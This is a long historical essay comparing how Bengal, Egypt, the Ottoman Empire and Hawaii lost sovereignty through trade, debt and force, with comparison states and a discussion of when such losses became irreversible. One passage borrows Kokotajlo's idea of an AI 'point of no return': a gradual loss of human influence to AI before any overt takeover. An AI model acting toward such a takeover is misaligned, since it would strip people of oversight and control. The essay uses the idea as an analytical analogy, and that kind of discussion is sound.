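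People in both Britain and Bengal noticed the famine. In 1771, according to Morrisette's dissertation, *No Occasion for Coffins*, London newspapers printed a Company employee's description of it. Morrisette also traces early resistance to the Company in Bengal, including peasant banditry, to the famine's effects. In 1773 Parliament increased the British government's supervision of the Company. But Bandopadhyay argues that the British came to treat the famine mainly as a warning about corruption, first their own and then that of Indians. They improved their methods of rule without questioning whether they should rule Bengal.

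### Egypt under Ismail and under the British

Egyptians suffered long before the British invasion of 1882. Villagers had long owed the state unpaid labour, mostly digging and clearing canals. Saleh's study of the cotton boom found that the boom led large landowners to use more of this forced labour and middling farmers to buy more slaves. Taxes also rose. Lucie Duff Gordon, an Englishwoman living at Luxor, wrote home in 1867 that there was a new tax every day and that peasants had to pay tax on each animal they owned.

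The Nile flood of 1877 was very low, and by one contemporary estimate at least 10,000 people in Upper Egypt died in the famine that followed. Meanwhile, the khedive Ismail's officials were collecting taxes in advance to pay the foreign bondholders in May 1878. A villager could easily see that the tax collectors were ruining him, but he was less likely to know that the British and French governments had insisted on the payment.

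The occupation eased some of these burdens. The government improved irrigation and lowered some taxes, and by the early 1890s it paid for most work on the canals. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person was about 39 per cent higher in 1913 than in 1870, although the early figures are very rough.

British officials treated such gains as proof that Egyptians accepted their rule. In *Egypt's Occupation*, the historian Aaron Jakes calls this thinking "colonial economism". Officials believed that Egyptians understood their own material interests but could not think about the public good, and so could take part in a modern economy but not govern themselves. Lord Cromer, who ran the occupation until 1907, wrote in 1915 that material interests were "the only link between the governors and the governed". He regarded low taxes as the most important of them.

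Jakes argues that this shaped what the government did and was more than an excuse for collecting debts. Officials expected a peasant with water, secure land and a cheap loan to work harder and invest, so they encouraged foreign banks to lend on farmland. They also saw less need for peasants to have a say in government. After a British adviser took charge of the interior ministry in 1894, the government replaced customary village elections with appointments from above.

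Foreign money poured in from the late 1890s, and land and share prices soared. But the boom increased the rural inequality that the British had promised to reduce. Banks put their money wherever it earned the most, which was often not in small farms. Share prices collapsed in the spring of 1907, and many peasants then defaulted on their mortgages. According to a review of the book in Jadaliyya, debt had left the peasants relatively defenceless when the crisis came.

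Egyptian critics had disputed official claims about prosperity before the crash. In December 1905 the journalist Ahmad Hilmi called official boasts about rising wealth "gilded speech". Some nationalist writers argued that prosperity could not make foreign rule legitimate, while others questioned whether most Egyptians were prospering at all. In June 1906, after villagers at Dinshaway fought with British officers who were shooting pigeons there, a special court had four villagers hanged and others flogged. According to Jakes, the nationalist press used the case to rebut British claims that prosperity had won Egyptians over.

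Much of this evidence comes from journalists and the khedive's spies, who all had reason to look for discontent, so it can't show how many peasants opposed the occupation during the boom. The British had no good way of knowing either, because they had closed most of the channels through which peasants could object and had troops in Cairo. Officials took prosperity as a sign of consent and blamed unrest on poverty, as they did when they attributed the mass revolt of 1919 to wartime hardship. By this reasoning, no protest could count as a political objection to British rule.

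### The Ottoman lands after 1881

Economic growth also continued after foreign bondholders began collecting Ottoman taxes. For the territory of modern Turkey, Maddison estimated output per person at $825 in 1870 and $1,213 in 1913, in 1990 prices. This growth of about 0.9 per cent a year was slower than in western Europe but raised average income by almost half. Two dates are too few to show whether growth sped up after the OPDA started work in 1881. The estimates also cover only part of the empire, which still held Syria, Iraq and much of the Balkans for most of the period.

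Some producers gained directly from the OPDA, such as the silk growers it trained. Tobacco growers did much worse under the Régie, and they could easily tell who was harming them because they dealt directly with the company's inspectors and armed guards. Their smuggling and riots did not end the monopoly. Their losses were severe in the tobacco districts but barely visible in national output.

### Hawaii's sugar and its people

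By 1890 Hawaii was exporting goods worth about $144 per inhabitant. Most of the profit went to a few planters. Contract labourers cut the sugar cane, and courts could imprison those who left before their contracts ended.

Meanwhile, the Native Hawaiian population was falling. Estimates for 1778, when James Cook brought the first known European ships to the islands, range from about 200,000 to 800,000. The figures below come from missionary and government censuses and include people of part-Hawaiian descent.

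| Year | Native Hawaiians | Share of total population | Average yearly fall since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 130,000 | Nearly all | – |
| 1853 | 71,000 | 97% | 2.9% |
| 1872 | 51,500 | 91% | 1.7% |
| 1890 | 40,600 | 45% | 1.3% |
| 1896 | 39,500 | 36% | 0.5% |

Introduced diseases such as measles, influenza, smallpox and venereal infections caused most of the population decline. The reciprocity treaty took effect only in 1876, after the population had fallen by well over half, and the decline then slowed, so the treaty cannot have been the main cause. It may have worsened the decline somewhat, because the sugar boom brought more ships and crowded labour camps. A smallpox outbreak in 1881, which probably arrived on a ship carrying Chinese labourers, killed nearly 300 people.

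The treaty had a much larger effect on the Native Hawaiian share of the population. Between 1872 and 1890, the number of other residents rose from about 5,400 to 49,400, mostly because planters recruited workers abroad. If the Native Hawaiian population had stayed at its 1872 level, its share would still have dropped from 91 to 51 per cent. The share actually fell to 45 per cent, so immigration explains most of the change and deaths explain the rest.

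Native Hawaiians also began losing land before the treaty. Hancock's *On the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Monarchy, 1893* describes how the kingdom introduced private ownership of land in the 1840s, partly to protect it from foreign governments. By the traditional estimate, ordinary Hawaiians gained title to only about 1 per cent of the land. Newer research places more emphasis on how inventively they fought in court to keep their land.

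High taxes forced small farmers to earn cash, and many lost their plots. Under one law, if the owner of a homestead died without heirs, the land passed to whoever owned the surrounding property, often a planter, so deaths from disease helped the plantations expand. Hancock compares the result to the enclosure of common land in Britain, because families who had lived by growing their own food had to find paid work. The sugar boom made this land and its water more valuable, and the sugar magnate Claus Spreckels diverted whole streams to his fields.

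Some Hawaiians saw the political danger early. In the 1870s Joseph Nāwahī, a Native Hawaiian legislator, opposed the reciprocity treaty as a first step towards annexation. The 1887 constitution's property requirements made it hard for Native Hawaiians to change the law through elections. Many petitioned Queen Liliuokalani for a different constitution, and Hancock says she was responding to them when she proposed one in January 1893.

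The largest protest came in 1897, after the government that replaced the monarchy signed a second annexation treaty with the United States. Hui Aloha ʻĀina, a patriotic league whose men's branch Nāwahī had once led, held meetings across the islands and collected 21,269 signatures against annexation, equal to more than half the Native Hawaiian population, including children. Another group, Hui Kālaiʻāina, gathered about 17,000 signatures for restoring the monarchy, and many people probably signed both petitions.

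Four delegates took a petition against Hawaii's annexation to Washington in December 1897 and lobbied senators. By February only 46 senators supported the annexation treaty, which needed 60 votes. The petition probably influenced some senators, although American sugar growers were also lobbying against Hawaiian competition. Five months later Congress annexed the islands by joint resolution instead.

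### What people could see before control passed

People suffered in all four cases. The idea that harm came only after control had passed fits Bengal best, because the forced contracts and the famine both followed Plassey. It fits Egypt badly, because heavy taxes and forced labour were already a burden before the creditors' demands made it worse. In Hawaii, disease and the loss of land began before the treaty, while the sugar slump came after the king had lost control of his cabinet but before the monarchy fell. The Ottoman tobacco growers suffered after 1881, when the government had already given up the tax.

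The evidence best supports the view that harm fell mainly on people with little power to stop it. Bengal's weavers, Egypt's peasants and Ottoman tobacco growers had no say in who set their taxes or prices. Native Hawaiians had more political power at first, but by 1897 they had to appeal to a foreign legislature, the US Senate.

Some powerful people did notice what was happening. Nawab Siraj-ud-Daula complained about the Company's fort and its trade passes in 1756. Ottoman officials resisted foreign loans because they feared intervention, and Egypt's chamber demanded a vote on the budget. It did not take a famine to make these people object to a loss of authority. Similarly, the 1897 petition against annexation did not claim that it would make Hawaiians poorer.

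Growth made such objections easier to dismiss. It gave many bankers, landowners and planters a reason to accept foreign influence, and it let officials like Cromer claim that everyone else accepted it too.

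## Whether trade and debt or armed force took sovereignty away

Foreign troops fought in Bengal and Egypt and landed in Hawaii. The Ottoman Empire gave up taxes to its creditors without being occupied, but kept most of its other powers. This could mean that armies took sovereignty away and trade and debt mattered much less than they seem to, or that the armies arrived only after trade and debt had done most of the damage.

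### Three rival explanations

According to the first explanation, a government that could not manage without its lenders or its main customer had to give up its sovereignty eventually, and troops only made the loss official. If so, a state as deeply in debt as Egypt, or as reliant on one market as Hawaii, should have lost sovereignty even if nobody sent soldiers, and the size of its own army should have made little difference.

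In a combined explanation, trade and debt weakened the state by taking its revenue and dividing its elite, and armed force then took the rest of its sovereignty. If this is right, a state should lose control of its taxes and budget before any soldiers arrive, and of everything else afterwards. A state entangled in trade and debt that has a good army or a strong protector should lose control of some of its taxes at most.

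The remaining possibility is that armed force was decisive, and trade and debt only supplied the motive. If so, equally indebted states should have fared differently depending on whether they could resist an attack and whether anyone wanted to attack them. States with no debt should also have lost sovereignty, and indebted states should have lost little control before the fighting began.

Threats make it harder to tell whether trade and debt or armed force took sovereignty away. A government that gives up control of a tax without a fight may be yielding to its debts or to the warships it expects if it refuses. The Ottoman government settled with its bondholders in 1881 partly to avoid a commission appointed by the great powers. A peaceful surrender is clear evidence that trade and debt were enough on their own only if refusal would not have led to the use of force.

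The order of events differs among the four cases. In Bengal, the East India Company collected taxes from only a few villages before Plassey, which fits the force explanation. Egypt fits the combined explanation, because creditors received its taxes from 1876 and the British army came in 1882. But force had also shaped Egypt long before it borrowed. In 1840 a British force landed at Beirut, defeated the army of Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, and made him withdraw from Syria (Tunçer 2021, *Foreign debt and colonisation in Egypt and Tunisia, 1862–82*). The settlement that followed limited Egypt's army to 18,000 men.

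### The selection problem

Historians write about Bengal, Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Hawaii together because all four lost sovereignty. The group cannot show how often heavy trade or borrowing leads to that loss, because it leaves out states that traded or borrowed just as heavily and came to no harm.

Suppose that 50 states have heavy foreign trade or debt and 50 do not, and that 10 in each group lose their sovereignty. Heavy trade or debt then makes no difference to the outcome. But a historian who studies only the 10 states in the first group that fell will find heavy trade or debt in every one and may conclude that it was the cause. To test that conclusion, the historian also needs to study the 40 states in the first group that survived and the 10 in the second that fell. The Zulu kingdom is a real example of the latter. It owed nothing to European bondholders, and a British army conquered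 it in 1879.

### How often default led to foreign control

*Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010) examines states that defaulted between 1870 and 1913. It uses "supersanction" for cases in which a defaulter lost control of its public finances to outsiders or faced actual or threatened military intervention. Mitchener and Weidenmier documented twelve supersanctions, according to *'Propitious contrast'* (Maerean, Pedersen and Sharp, 2022), a study of Balkan borrowing. After a supersanction, governments managed their budgets more strictly, spent no further time in default and became much less likely to default on new loans.

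Tunçer's chapter lists nine states that defaulted between the late 1860s and 1898: Tunisia, the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Spain, Argentina, Portugal, Greece, Serbia and Brazil. Five of them, all in the Middle East, North Africa or the Balkans, came under foreign financial control. Creditor powers then occupied two of those five, Tunisia and Egypt. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Peru, but it suggests that default often led to foreign control and less often to occupation.

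Mitchener and Weidenmier's twelve cases cannot show whether debt or force took sovereignty away, because their definition covers both. A debt commission that a government accepted after negotiation counts the same as a gunboat. Governments could also have mixed motives for sending gunboats. Venezuela had stopped paying its bondholders when Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded it in 1902, but the three governments were also demanding compensation for damage to their citizens' property.

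In an earlier study, which Maerean and colleagues summarise, the same two economists found that a threat could be enough. After the United States threatened to intervene in Central American and Caribbean countries that did not pay their debts, their bonds rose considerably in price and several countries reached settlements.

### Romania, Greece and Serbia

The Balkan states of Romania, Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece make a useful comparison because all four had been under Ottoman rule, were independent or nearly so by 1878, and borrowed abroad to build railways and equip armies. Bulgaria, Greece and Serbia eventually gave foreign creditors direct access to pledged revenue, but Romania never did.

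Romania avoided this even though its debt was about as heavy relative to revenue as its neighbours' debts. By 1900 its government was spending 40 per cent of its revenue on repaying loans, and in 1914 it owed about £67.3 million, just over half of it to German investors. But while Serbia pledged revenue for every loan it took, Romania pledged specific revenues only for its first two, both in 1880, and its own officials went on collecting those revenues.

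Maerean and colleagues think exports made most of the difference. They collected monthly bond prices from Berlin and London for 1880 to 1913 and compared the interest each country paid with the interest on British government bonds. The gap was smaller for countries with higher exports per person, and Romania exported far more per person than the other three. In 1900 it was the world's third-largest oil producer, and by 1910 its wheat exports ranked fourth in the world by value. It also stayed out of war until 1913, and its central bank held little government debt.

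They suggest that lenders saw Romania's exports as potential collateral, which foreigners could seize if it defaulted. They found no direct discussion of this in the Berlin financial newspaper they used. If they are right, Romania escaped foreign control partly because lenders believed that such control would work. The simpler reading is that Romania's strong exports let it pay its debts, so nobody had occasion to take over its taxes. Romania's case shows that heavy debt need not end in default, but not what would have happened if the country had defaulted.

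Romania's later loans did come with conditions. Between 1900 and 1914 it raised about £43.5 million in Germany on the understanding that it would buy railway stock and weapons from German companies. The loans tied Romania to German industry, but it kept control of its taxes.

Greece defaulted in 1893 and Serbia in 1895, and both accepted foreign control over some of their revenue. In Serbia, bondholders' representatives joined the board that ran the state monopolies, but Serbs kept the majority. Greece resisted its creditors for about four years and accepted a control commission only after losing the war of 1897. Military defeat therefore helped impose foreign control on Greece, though its creditors had not fought the war.

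Neither country lost control of the rest of its government. Both went to war in 1912 and came out with much more territory. Serbia also survived a trade war with Austria-Hungary, its largest customer, which closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906 in a dispute over a Serbian customs agreement and a contract for artillery. Serbia found other buyers, built meat-packing plants and bought its guns in France. Hawaii had no comparable alternative when its sugar lost its advantage in the American market.

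### Canada and Siam

Canada's reciprocity treaty with the United States resembled Hawaii's. From 1854 to 1866, the two sides admitted each other's grain, timber, fish, coal and other natural products free of duty. In 1849, after Britain withdrew its preferences for colonial goods, several hundred Montreal merchants and politicians had signed a manifesto calling for annexation to the United States. The treaty removed much of their reason for wanting annexation.

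The United States ended the treaty in 1866, partly because Canada had raised duties on American manufactures and partly out of anger at Britain's conduct during the Civil War. The American consul-general in Canada predicted that losing the American market would push the colonies into the Union. Instead, three of them united in 1867 as a self-governing dominion under the British Crown. They could still sell timber and wheat to Britain, and an American invasion would have meant war with the British Empire.

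Canada was a colony, so it had no full sovereignty to lose. Its case tests only whether a reciprocity treaty with a much larger neighbour leads to annexation. Canada was not annexed, even after the neighbour suddenly withdrew the treaty's benefits. But Canada had both another market and a protector, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

Siam, now Thailand, had no protector. In 1855 it signed a treaty with Britain that limited its import duties to 3 per cent and put British subjects under the authority of their own consul. Similar treaties with other countries followed, and rice exports grew quickly. For decades Siam could not set its own tariff, so it failed the first test of effective sovereignty. But it took no foreign loan until 1905, and its kings hired advisers from several countries.

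Siam lost territory through force. In July 1893 French warships fought their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya river and anchored at Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims to the land east of the Mekong. It later surrendered more territory to France, and in 1909 it gave Britain its rights over four Malay states. But neither power took the centre of the country. In 1896 they had promised each other not to send troops into the Chao Phraya basin, because each preferred an independent Siam to a shared border with the other.

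### Japan and Grant's warning

Japan also traded under unequal treaties, but it was more careful with foreign credit. Reformers took power in the emperor's name in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. By June 1875 the new government had paid off about $4 million that the former feudal lords owed foreign traders, according to *Japan's Balance of International Payments*. From then until 1895 it relied mainly on domestic credit. *Foreign Capital in Economic Development* counts only two long-term foreign loans between 1868 and 1895, worth £3.4 million in total. By comparison, Egypt's ruler had signed for £32 million in a single loan in 1873.

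A bad experience with the first loan encouraged this caution. In 1870 the government's English agent, Horatio Nelson Lay, agreed to lend it money at 12 per cent, then raised the money from the London public at 9 per cent, intending to keep the difference. The government also had a better source of money at home after it introduced a land tax in 1873. Taxes had covered only about a tenth of its spending in 1868, but after the land tax was introduced they roughly covered its spending until 1877.

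In the summer of 1879 two foreign visitors to Japan cited Egypt as a warning about foreign debt. One was John Pope Hennessy, the governor of Hong Kong, who spoke in June to Tokyo's chamber of commerce, with the finance minister, Okuma Shigenobu, in the audience. His speech survives in a dispatch published by the U.S. State Department. Hennessy said that Japan had borrowed almost entirely from its own people, so they received the interest. Egypt, he said, had borrowed abroad, and Britain and France were now insisting on appointing the khedive's finance minister.

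The other visitor was Ulysses Grant, the former American president, who had passed through Egypt and Turkey on a world tour. He met the emperor for two hours on 10 August. Baxter (2009), in *Informal Diplomacy in Meiji Japan*, reports that Grant strongly advised him against foreign borrowing and recommended repaying existing loans early. Grant named Egypt, Spain and Turkey as countries that had pledged so much of their resources that they had "nothing that they may call absolutely their own".

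It is uncertain how much difference Grant's advice made. *The Mikado, Guranto Shogun, and the Rhapsody of US-Japanese Relations* credits him with helping to persuade the government not to take on burdensome foreign debt. But the government had borrowed little abroad before he came, and some ministers ignored his advice soon after he left. In 1880 Okuma proposed a foreign loan of 50 million yen to replace Japan's depreciating paper money. Samurai Archives, an online reference work on Japanese history, records that the emperor issued a rescript against it. Okuma tried again, and the government adopted a new plan for foreign borrowing in the summer of 1881, according to *From “Ōkuma Finance” to “Matsukata Finance,” 1873–1881* (2020). Okuma lost office that autumn, and his successor reformed the currency without the loan. Grant probably strengthened the side that already opposed foreign loans,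 but the government still came close to taking one.

*Around the World with General Grant*, an account of the same tour, describes Chinese leaders who also understood how borrowing had weakened the independence of Turkey and Egypt. But China still had to borrow heavily in Europe after it lost a war with Japan in 1895, using its customs revenue as security for loans to pay the indemnity. In China, as in Greece, military defeat came before the debts that gave foreigners more control.

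Japan later gave up its caution without losing its independence. Between 1904 and 1913 it borrowed about a billion yen (roughly £100 million) in Britain and the United States, according to 1914-1918-online. It pledged its customs duties and tobacco revenue for some of the loans, as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire had done. Its creditors became wary, but they did not send commissioners to collect its taxes. By then Japan had defeated China and Russia, and it had kept up its payments.

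### Tunçer on why the outcomes differed

Tunisia gives better evidence than Egypt about the timing of conquest. Like Egypt, it was formally an Ottoman province with its own hereditary ruler, the bey. He took his first foreign loan in 1863 and doubled the poll tax to pay for it, which set off a revolt the next year. By 1867 interest and repayments exceeded the government's whole tax revenue, and the government defaulted. France wanted to run Tunisia's finances alone, but Britain and Italy objected, so all three joined an international commission that took over customs duties, the tobacco monopoly and other revenues.

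By the mid-1870s the commission seemed to be working. Revenue was rising, the government was paying its creditors on time, and in January 1876 a correspondent of The Times in Tunis compared its record favourably with the Ottoman government's. But France invaded in 1881. Tunçer traces this to the Congress of Berlin in 1878, which recognised Britain's acquisition of Cyprus. Britain then largely withdrew from Tunisian affairs and accepted French dominance there. Italy still objected but could not stop France, which gave raids across the Algerian border as its reason for sending troops.

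Tunçer argues that bondholders from several countries acted as a check on any single power. In Tunisia and Egypt, the debt commission became an obstacle to colonisation because it gave other governments a say that the dominant power wanted to remove. This is evidence against the idea that debt commissions led smoothly to conquest. But the loans had brought the foreign officials in, so it does not show that the debt was harmless.

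Investors preferred conquest to shared control. Tunisian and Egyptian bonds paid higher interest than French and British ones, and the gap narrowed significantly around the time of the occupations. In the Ottoman Empire, by contrast, Tunçer thinks that having bondholders of several nationalities contributed to the OPDA's success, so shared control alone does not explain the different results. One likely reason is that France in Tunisia and Britain in Egypt were each strong enough to act alone, while no single power could take the Ottoman Empire without alarming the rest.

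Tunçer's *Sovereign Debt and International Financial Control* (2015) compares Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Serbia and Greece, and pays more attention to politics inside the debtor states. It argues that domestic politics and taxation strongly influenced how willing each government was to borrow and how it treated foreign control. Domestic politics may explain why foreign control worked fairly well in the Ottoman Empire, whose government cooperated with it. It explains less about why France invaded Tunisia, since the bey's government had also cooperated for years beforehand.

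### Comparing the cases

The table compares eleven cases at the time when outsiders gained the most control, or might have done.

| State | Military position | Position of other outside powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1757–1765 | Defeated twice by the Company | French already beaten in Bengal | Company took the revenue, then the government |
| Egypt, 1882 | Defeated by Britain | France stood aside | British occupation |
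| Tunisia, 1881 | Too weak to stop France | Britain stood aside, Italy objected | French protectorate |
| Hawaii, 1893 | Hardly any army | No other power intervened | Monarchy overthrown, annexation five years later |
| Ottoman Empire, 1881 | Large army, recently defeated by Russia | Several rivals | Creditors collected some taxes |
| Greece, 1898 | Recently defeated by the Ottomans | Six powers shared control | Creditors' powers controlled some taxes |
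| Serbia, 1895 | Small army | Austria-Hungary and Russia competed | Creditors supervised some revenue |
| Romania, 1880–1913 | Not at war until 1913 | Several rivals | No foreign financial control |
| Canada, 1866 | Under British protection | Britain opposed annexation | Remained British |
| Siam, 1893–1909 | Too weak to stop France | Britain and France kept each other out of the centre | Independent, but lost outlying territory |
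| Japan, 1868–1913 | Weak at first, later strong | Several rivals | No foreign financial control |

The four states that lost their whole government were militarily weak, and each also faced an outsider that no other strong power was willing to stop. Military weakness alone does not explain their loss, because Siam and Greece both survived, even though Siam could not keep French ships away from its capital and Greece had just lost a war.

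Rivalry therefore fits the cases in the table best, though hindsight makes the fit look better than it is. In 1881 an observer would have counted Egypt among the states with several powers competing over it, because Britain and France shared control of its finances. Egypt looks like a case of weak rivalry only because France later refused to fight. Tunisia is a more convincing case because Britain withdrew as a rival three years before the invasion. Rivals can also agree to divide a country, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland in the eighteenth century. Siam lost its outlying territory in much the same way.

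A state's ability to raise taxes seems to have affected how much it borrowed abroad more than whether it was conquered. Japan's land tax let it manage without large foreign loans when it was weak, while Tunisia's attempt to raise taxes caused a revolt. But growing revenue did not always keep creditors out. Pamuk's *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective* finds that the central government's revenue rose more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War, a period that includes the default and the decades of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration. Bengal's large, well-organised revenue made it more attractive to the East India Company.

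Having several trading partners protected a state much better against dangers from trade than against an army. Hawaii sold nearly everything to one country. In 1877–78, according to Hennessy's figures, Britain accounted for just under half of Japan's trade with its five main partners, while China, France and the United States each accounted for between about 15 and 20 per cent. Canada and Serbia each depended more on one neighbour than Japan did on Britain, but both found other buyers when that neighbour closed its market.

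### Which explanation fits best

Trade and debt combined with armed force explain these cases better than either does alone, though a state could lose some of its taxes to debt with little or no fighting, as Serbia and the Ottoman Empire did. Foreign soldiers were present in all four cases in which outsiders took over the whole government. Romania, Greece and Serbia kept their governments, which trade and debt alone cannot easily explain. Egypt had already lost control of more than half its revenue six years before the invasion, so force alone cannot explain that loss. Bengal is the exception, because the Company won its battles before it took the revenue.

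Eleven cases can support this only weakly. Even if each of the four factors had just two values, they could combine in sixteen ways, which is more than the number of cases. The cases also influenced one another. The Congress of Berlin alone helped shape events in Tunisia, the Ottoman Empire, Romania and Serbia, and the Ottoman default of 1875 cut off Egypt's credit. The comparison states have a selection problem too, because they are mostly well-known survivors.

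Newfoundland, which is not usually listed among these cases, lost its self-government through debt without any use of force. It was a self-governing dominion within the British Empire, with its own parliament and taxes. It had borrowed heavily for a railway and for the First World War, and by 1933 interest took more than half its revenue. Britain offered help on condition that the island give up self-government, and its legislature agreed. In February 1934 a commission appointed in London took over. Newfoundland's people were already British subjects, which must have made this easier to accept.

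## When the loss became irreversible, and how some states regained control

Newfoundland's loss of self-government in 1934 was reversible for fourteen years. Britain promised to restore self-government once the island could support itself and its people asked for it. By 1948 the island had savings, and its voters could have had their own government back. They chose instead, by about 52 to 48 per cent, to join Canada.

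Failing to regain control does not mean that regaining it was impossible. The point of no return is the time after which those losing control can no longer realistically regain it, whether or not harm is yet visible. In 2020 Kokotajlo defined it, for AI, as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk", but added that it would probably be a long, gradual decline in influence. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argues that the point of no return could come years before any AI holds political power, and that the decline may already have begun.

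His definition refers to a particular "we", so when the loss became irreversible depends on which people are meant and what means they had. Even after a dynasty could no longer regain control, the people it ruled may still have been able to.

It also helps to separate three conditions:

- A loss is unnoticed if the people affected do not yet know that they have lost control. In 1757 the Jagat Seths thought they were only getting a different nawab.
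- A loss is costly to undo if a government could reverse it but would suffer for doing so. In 1886 Hawaii could have ended its reciprocity treaty with a year's notice, but this would have ruined many planters.
- A loss is permanent if nobody who wants control back has a realistic way to get it.

A loss can be obvious and still permanent, or unnoticed and still cheap to undo. Publicity helps only while some means of reversal remains.

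### Mir Qasim's war

Mir Qasim, whom the East India Company made nawab of Bengal in 1760, tried harder than any later nawab to reverse the result of Plassey. He had given the Company the revenue of three districts in return for the throne. He then moved his capital from Murshidabad to Monghyr in Bihar, farther from Calcutta. He set up workshops to make muskets and cannon, and had an Armenian commander, Gurgin Khan, drill infantry in the European style.

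Mir Qasim quarrelled with the Company mainly over its employees' private trade, which still escaped inland duties. Late in 1762 the Company's governor, Henry Vansittart, agreed that the employees would pay 9 per cent. His council rejected the agreement and offered 2.5 per cent on salt alone. Mir Qasim responded by abolishing inland duties for everyone, but the council demanded that he keep taxing his own subjects.

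In June 1763 William Ellis, who ran the Company's trading post at Patna, seized the city. Troops of the nawab, Mir Qasim, retook it, and war followed. The Company won at Katwa and Giria, stormed a fortified position at Udhua Nala in September, and held Monghyr and Patna by November. Mir Qasim had his British prisoners killed and fled to Awadh, where he formed the alliance that lost at Buxar the next year.

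The Company's victory was less certain than it looks now. In September 1764 a battalion of its sepoys mutinied, and the commander, Hector Munro, had two dozen of them executed by cannon. Six weeks later he needed the remaining sepoys to win the Battle of Buxar.

Plassey was therefore hard to undo but probably not final, because a determined nawab could still use Bengal's taxes to build an army. After Buxar, the Company took the taxes too. No later nawab had the money to try again, so 1764–65 is the best date for when the nawabs' loss became irreversible.

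### Egypt and Hawaii

The Urabi movement was Egypt's last serious attempt to regain control before the British occupation. Egypt had lost control of its finances in stages. By 1880 the government could not amend the debt settlement without the consent of the European powers, but until 1882 the chamber of deputies might still have won control over the rest of the budget. The British victory at Tel el-Kebir that September ended this possibility for about forty years.

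Queen Liliuokalani of Hawaii tried to recover the monarchy's powers on 14 January 1893. Her proposed constitution would have let her appoint the upper house of the legislature and limited the vote to Hawaiian subjects. But under the constitution of 1887 she needed a minister's signature, and her cabinet refused to sign. She announced a delay, and her opponents overthrew her three days later.

Two later attempts at resistance make it doubtful that Hawaii's loss of sovereignty became irreversible in 1893. In January 1895 royalists under Robert Wilcox, a part-Hawaiian politician, took up arms against the new republic, which defeated them within weeks and imprisoned the queen. The petitioners who opposed the annexation treaty in 1897 did better, since it never got enough votes in the Senate. Hawaii remained legally a separate country until Congress annexed it by joint resolution in July 1898,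 though most Native Hawaiians had little say in its government. Restoring the monarchy was probably no longer possible by 1895, three years before the islands lost their independence.

### The Ottoman suspensions of 1914

The Ottoman government suspended debt payments, including those to the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (OPDA), on 2 August 1914, as the countries that restricted it went to war with each other. The suspension was originally for one month. According to 1914-1918-online, merchants and banks had asked for it, and the law deferring loan payments stayed in force throughout the war.

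On 9 September 1914 the Ottoman government told foreign embassies that the capitulations would end on 1 October. The edict, reprinted in the Qatar Digital Library's *The Capitulations*, abolished all the "financial, economic, judicial and administrative privileges" that foreigners held under them. Genell's *From Law to Force* (2026) describes parades across the empire and newspapers from Istanbul to Baghdad that celebrated "independence". Ottoman officials had sought this since 1856 through legal reform and negotiation, but this time they acted without asking the foreign powers for consent.

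All the powers protested, even Germany, which had signed a secret alliance with the empire on 2 August. According to a later memorandum by British residents of Constantinople, also held by the Qatar Digital Library, the powers argued that one party could not cancel a treaty alone. But none of the European powers could spare the troops to enforce their treaties immediately.

The empire lost these gains when it was defeated. The Allies occupied Constantinople after the armistice of October 1918, and the capitulations came back into force, as the thesis *Kapitülasyonların kaldırılması* notes. In August 1920 the sultan's government signed the Treaty of Sèvres, which would have given a commission of British, French and Italian members more control than the OPDA had ever had, by letting it revise the budget before parliament saw it.

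### The danger of hindsight

The Ottoman state's loss of sovereignty had proved reversible by the autumn of 1923. Three years earlier, an observer could reasonably have concluded that it had become irreversible long before, perhaps when the state defaulted in 1875 or ceded taxes in 1881. Historians might still accept that conclusion if the Turkish nationalists had lost their war against Greece.

A loss of sovereignty can look irreversible from an early date only because later attempts to regain control failed. Suppose a state makes four attempts, each with a one-in-five chance of success. There is about a 41 per cent chance that all four fail. A historian who sees four failures may conclude that the first defeat settled everything, even though the last attempt was as likely to succeed as the first.

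Evidence from the time is a better guide than the outcome to when a loss of sovereignty became irreversible. This evidence includes the money and soldiers a government still had, the allies it could expect and what its opponents feared. The mutiny before Buxar and the missing Senate votes in 1898 suggest that those losses had not become irreversible earlier.

A late recovery can make a loss seem more reversible than it was for the people who suffered it. India became independent 182 years after the Company received the diwani, too late to help anyone who had lived under Mir Qasim.

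| Case | Candidate dates for the point of no return | Last serious attempts at reversal | When control returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 1757, 1764 or 1765 | Mir Qasim's war, 1763–64 | 1947, to India and Pakistan |
| Egypt | 1876, 1880 or 1882 | Urabi movement, 1881–82 | In stages, 1922–56 |
| Ottoman Empire | 1875, 1881 or 1918 | Suspensions of 1914, then war in 1919–22 | 1923–29, to the Turkish republic |
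| Hawaii | 1887, 1893 or 1898 | Proposed constitution of 1893, rising of 1895, petition of 1897 | Never |

The attempts listed for Bengal and Egypt are the last ones before the long period of British rule, not the later movements that succeeded.

### Lausanne and the end of Ottoman debt control

Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal, an Ottoman general, rejected the Treaty of Sèvres and set up their own government in Ankara. France made peace with them in 1921, and Soviet Russia sent them gold and weapons. In 1922 the nationalists drove the Greek army out of Anatolia. Britain was unwilling to fight another war alone, so the Allies agreed to negotiate a new treaty at Lausanne.

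According to *The Capitulations of the Ottoman Empire and the Question of their Abrogation*, no problem contributed more to the conference's difficulties than the capitulations. The Allies accepted the "complete abolition" of the capitulations in Article 28 of the treaty of 24 July 1923.

Turkey did not escape the debt, but it no longer had to pay all of it. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lausanne Peace Treaty Part II Financial Clauses* sets out how the treaty divided the debt among the states that now held former Ottoman land. Each state's share depended on how much revenue its territory had produced in the two financial years from 1910 to 1912. Let *b* be the share of the empire's revenue that came from the lands it lost after the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Let *a* be the share of the remaining revenue that came from the lands it lost under the Lausanne treaty. Then Turkey owed:

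- (1 − *b*) × (1 − *a*) of the loans made before 17 October 1912;
- (1 − *a*) of the loans made between then and 1 November 1914.

These shares were about 62 and 77 per cent. They imply that the Balkan lands had supplied about a fifth of the old empire's revenue, and the other lost lands just under a quarter of the rest.

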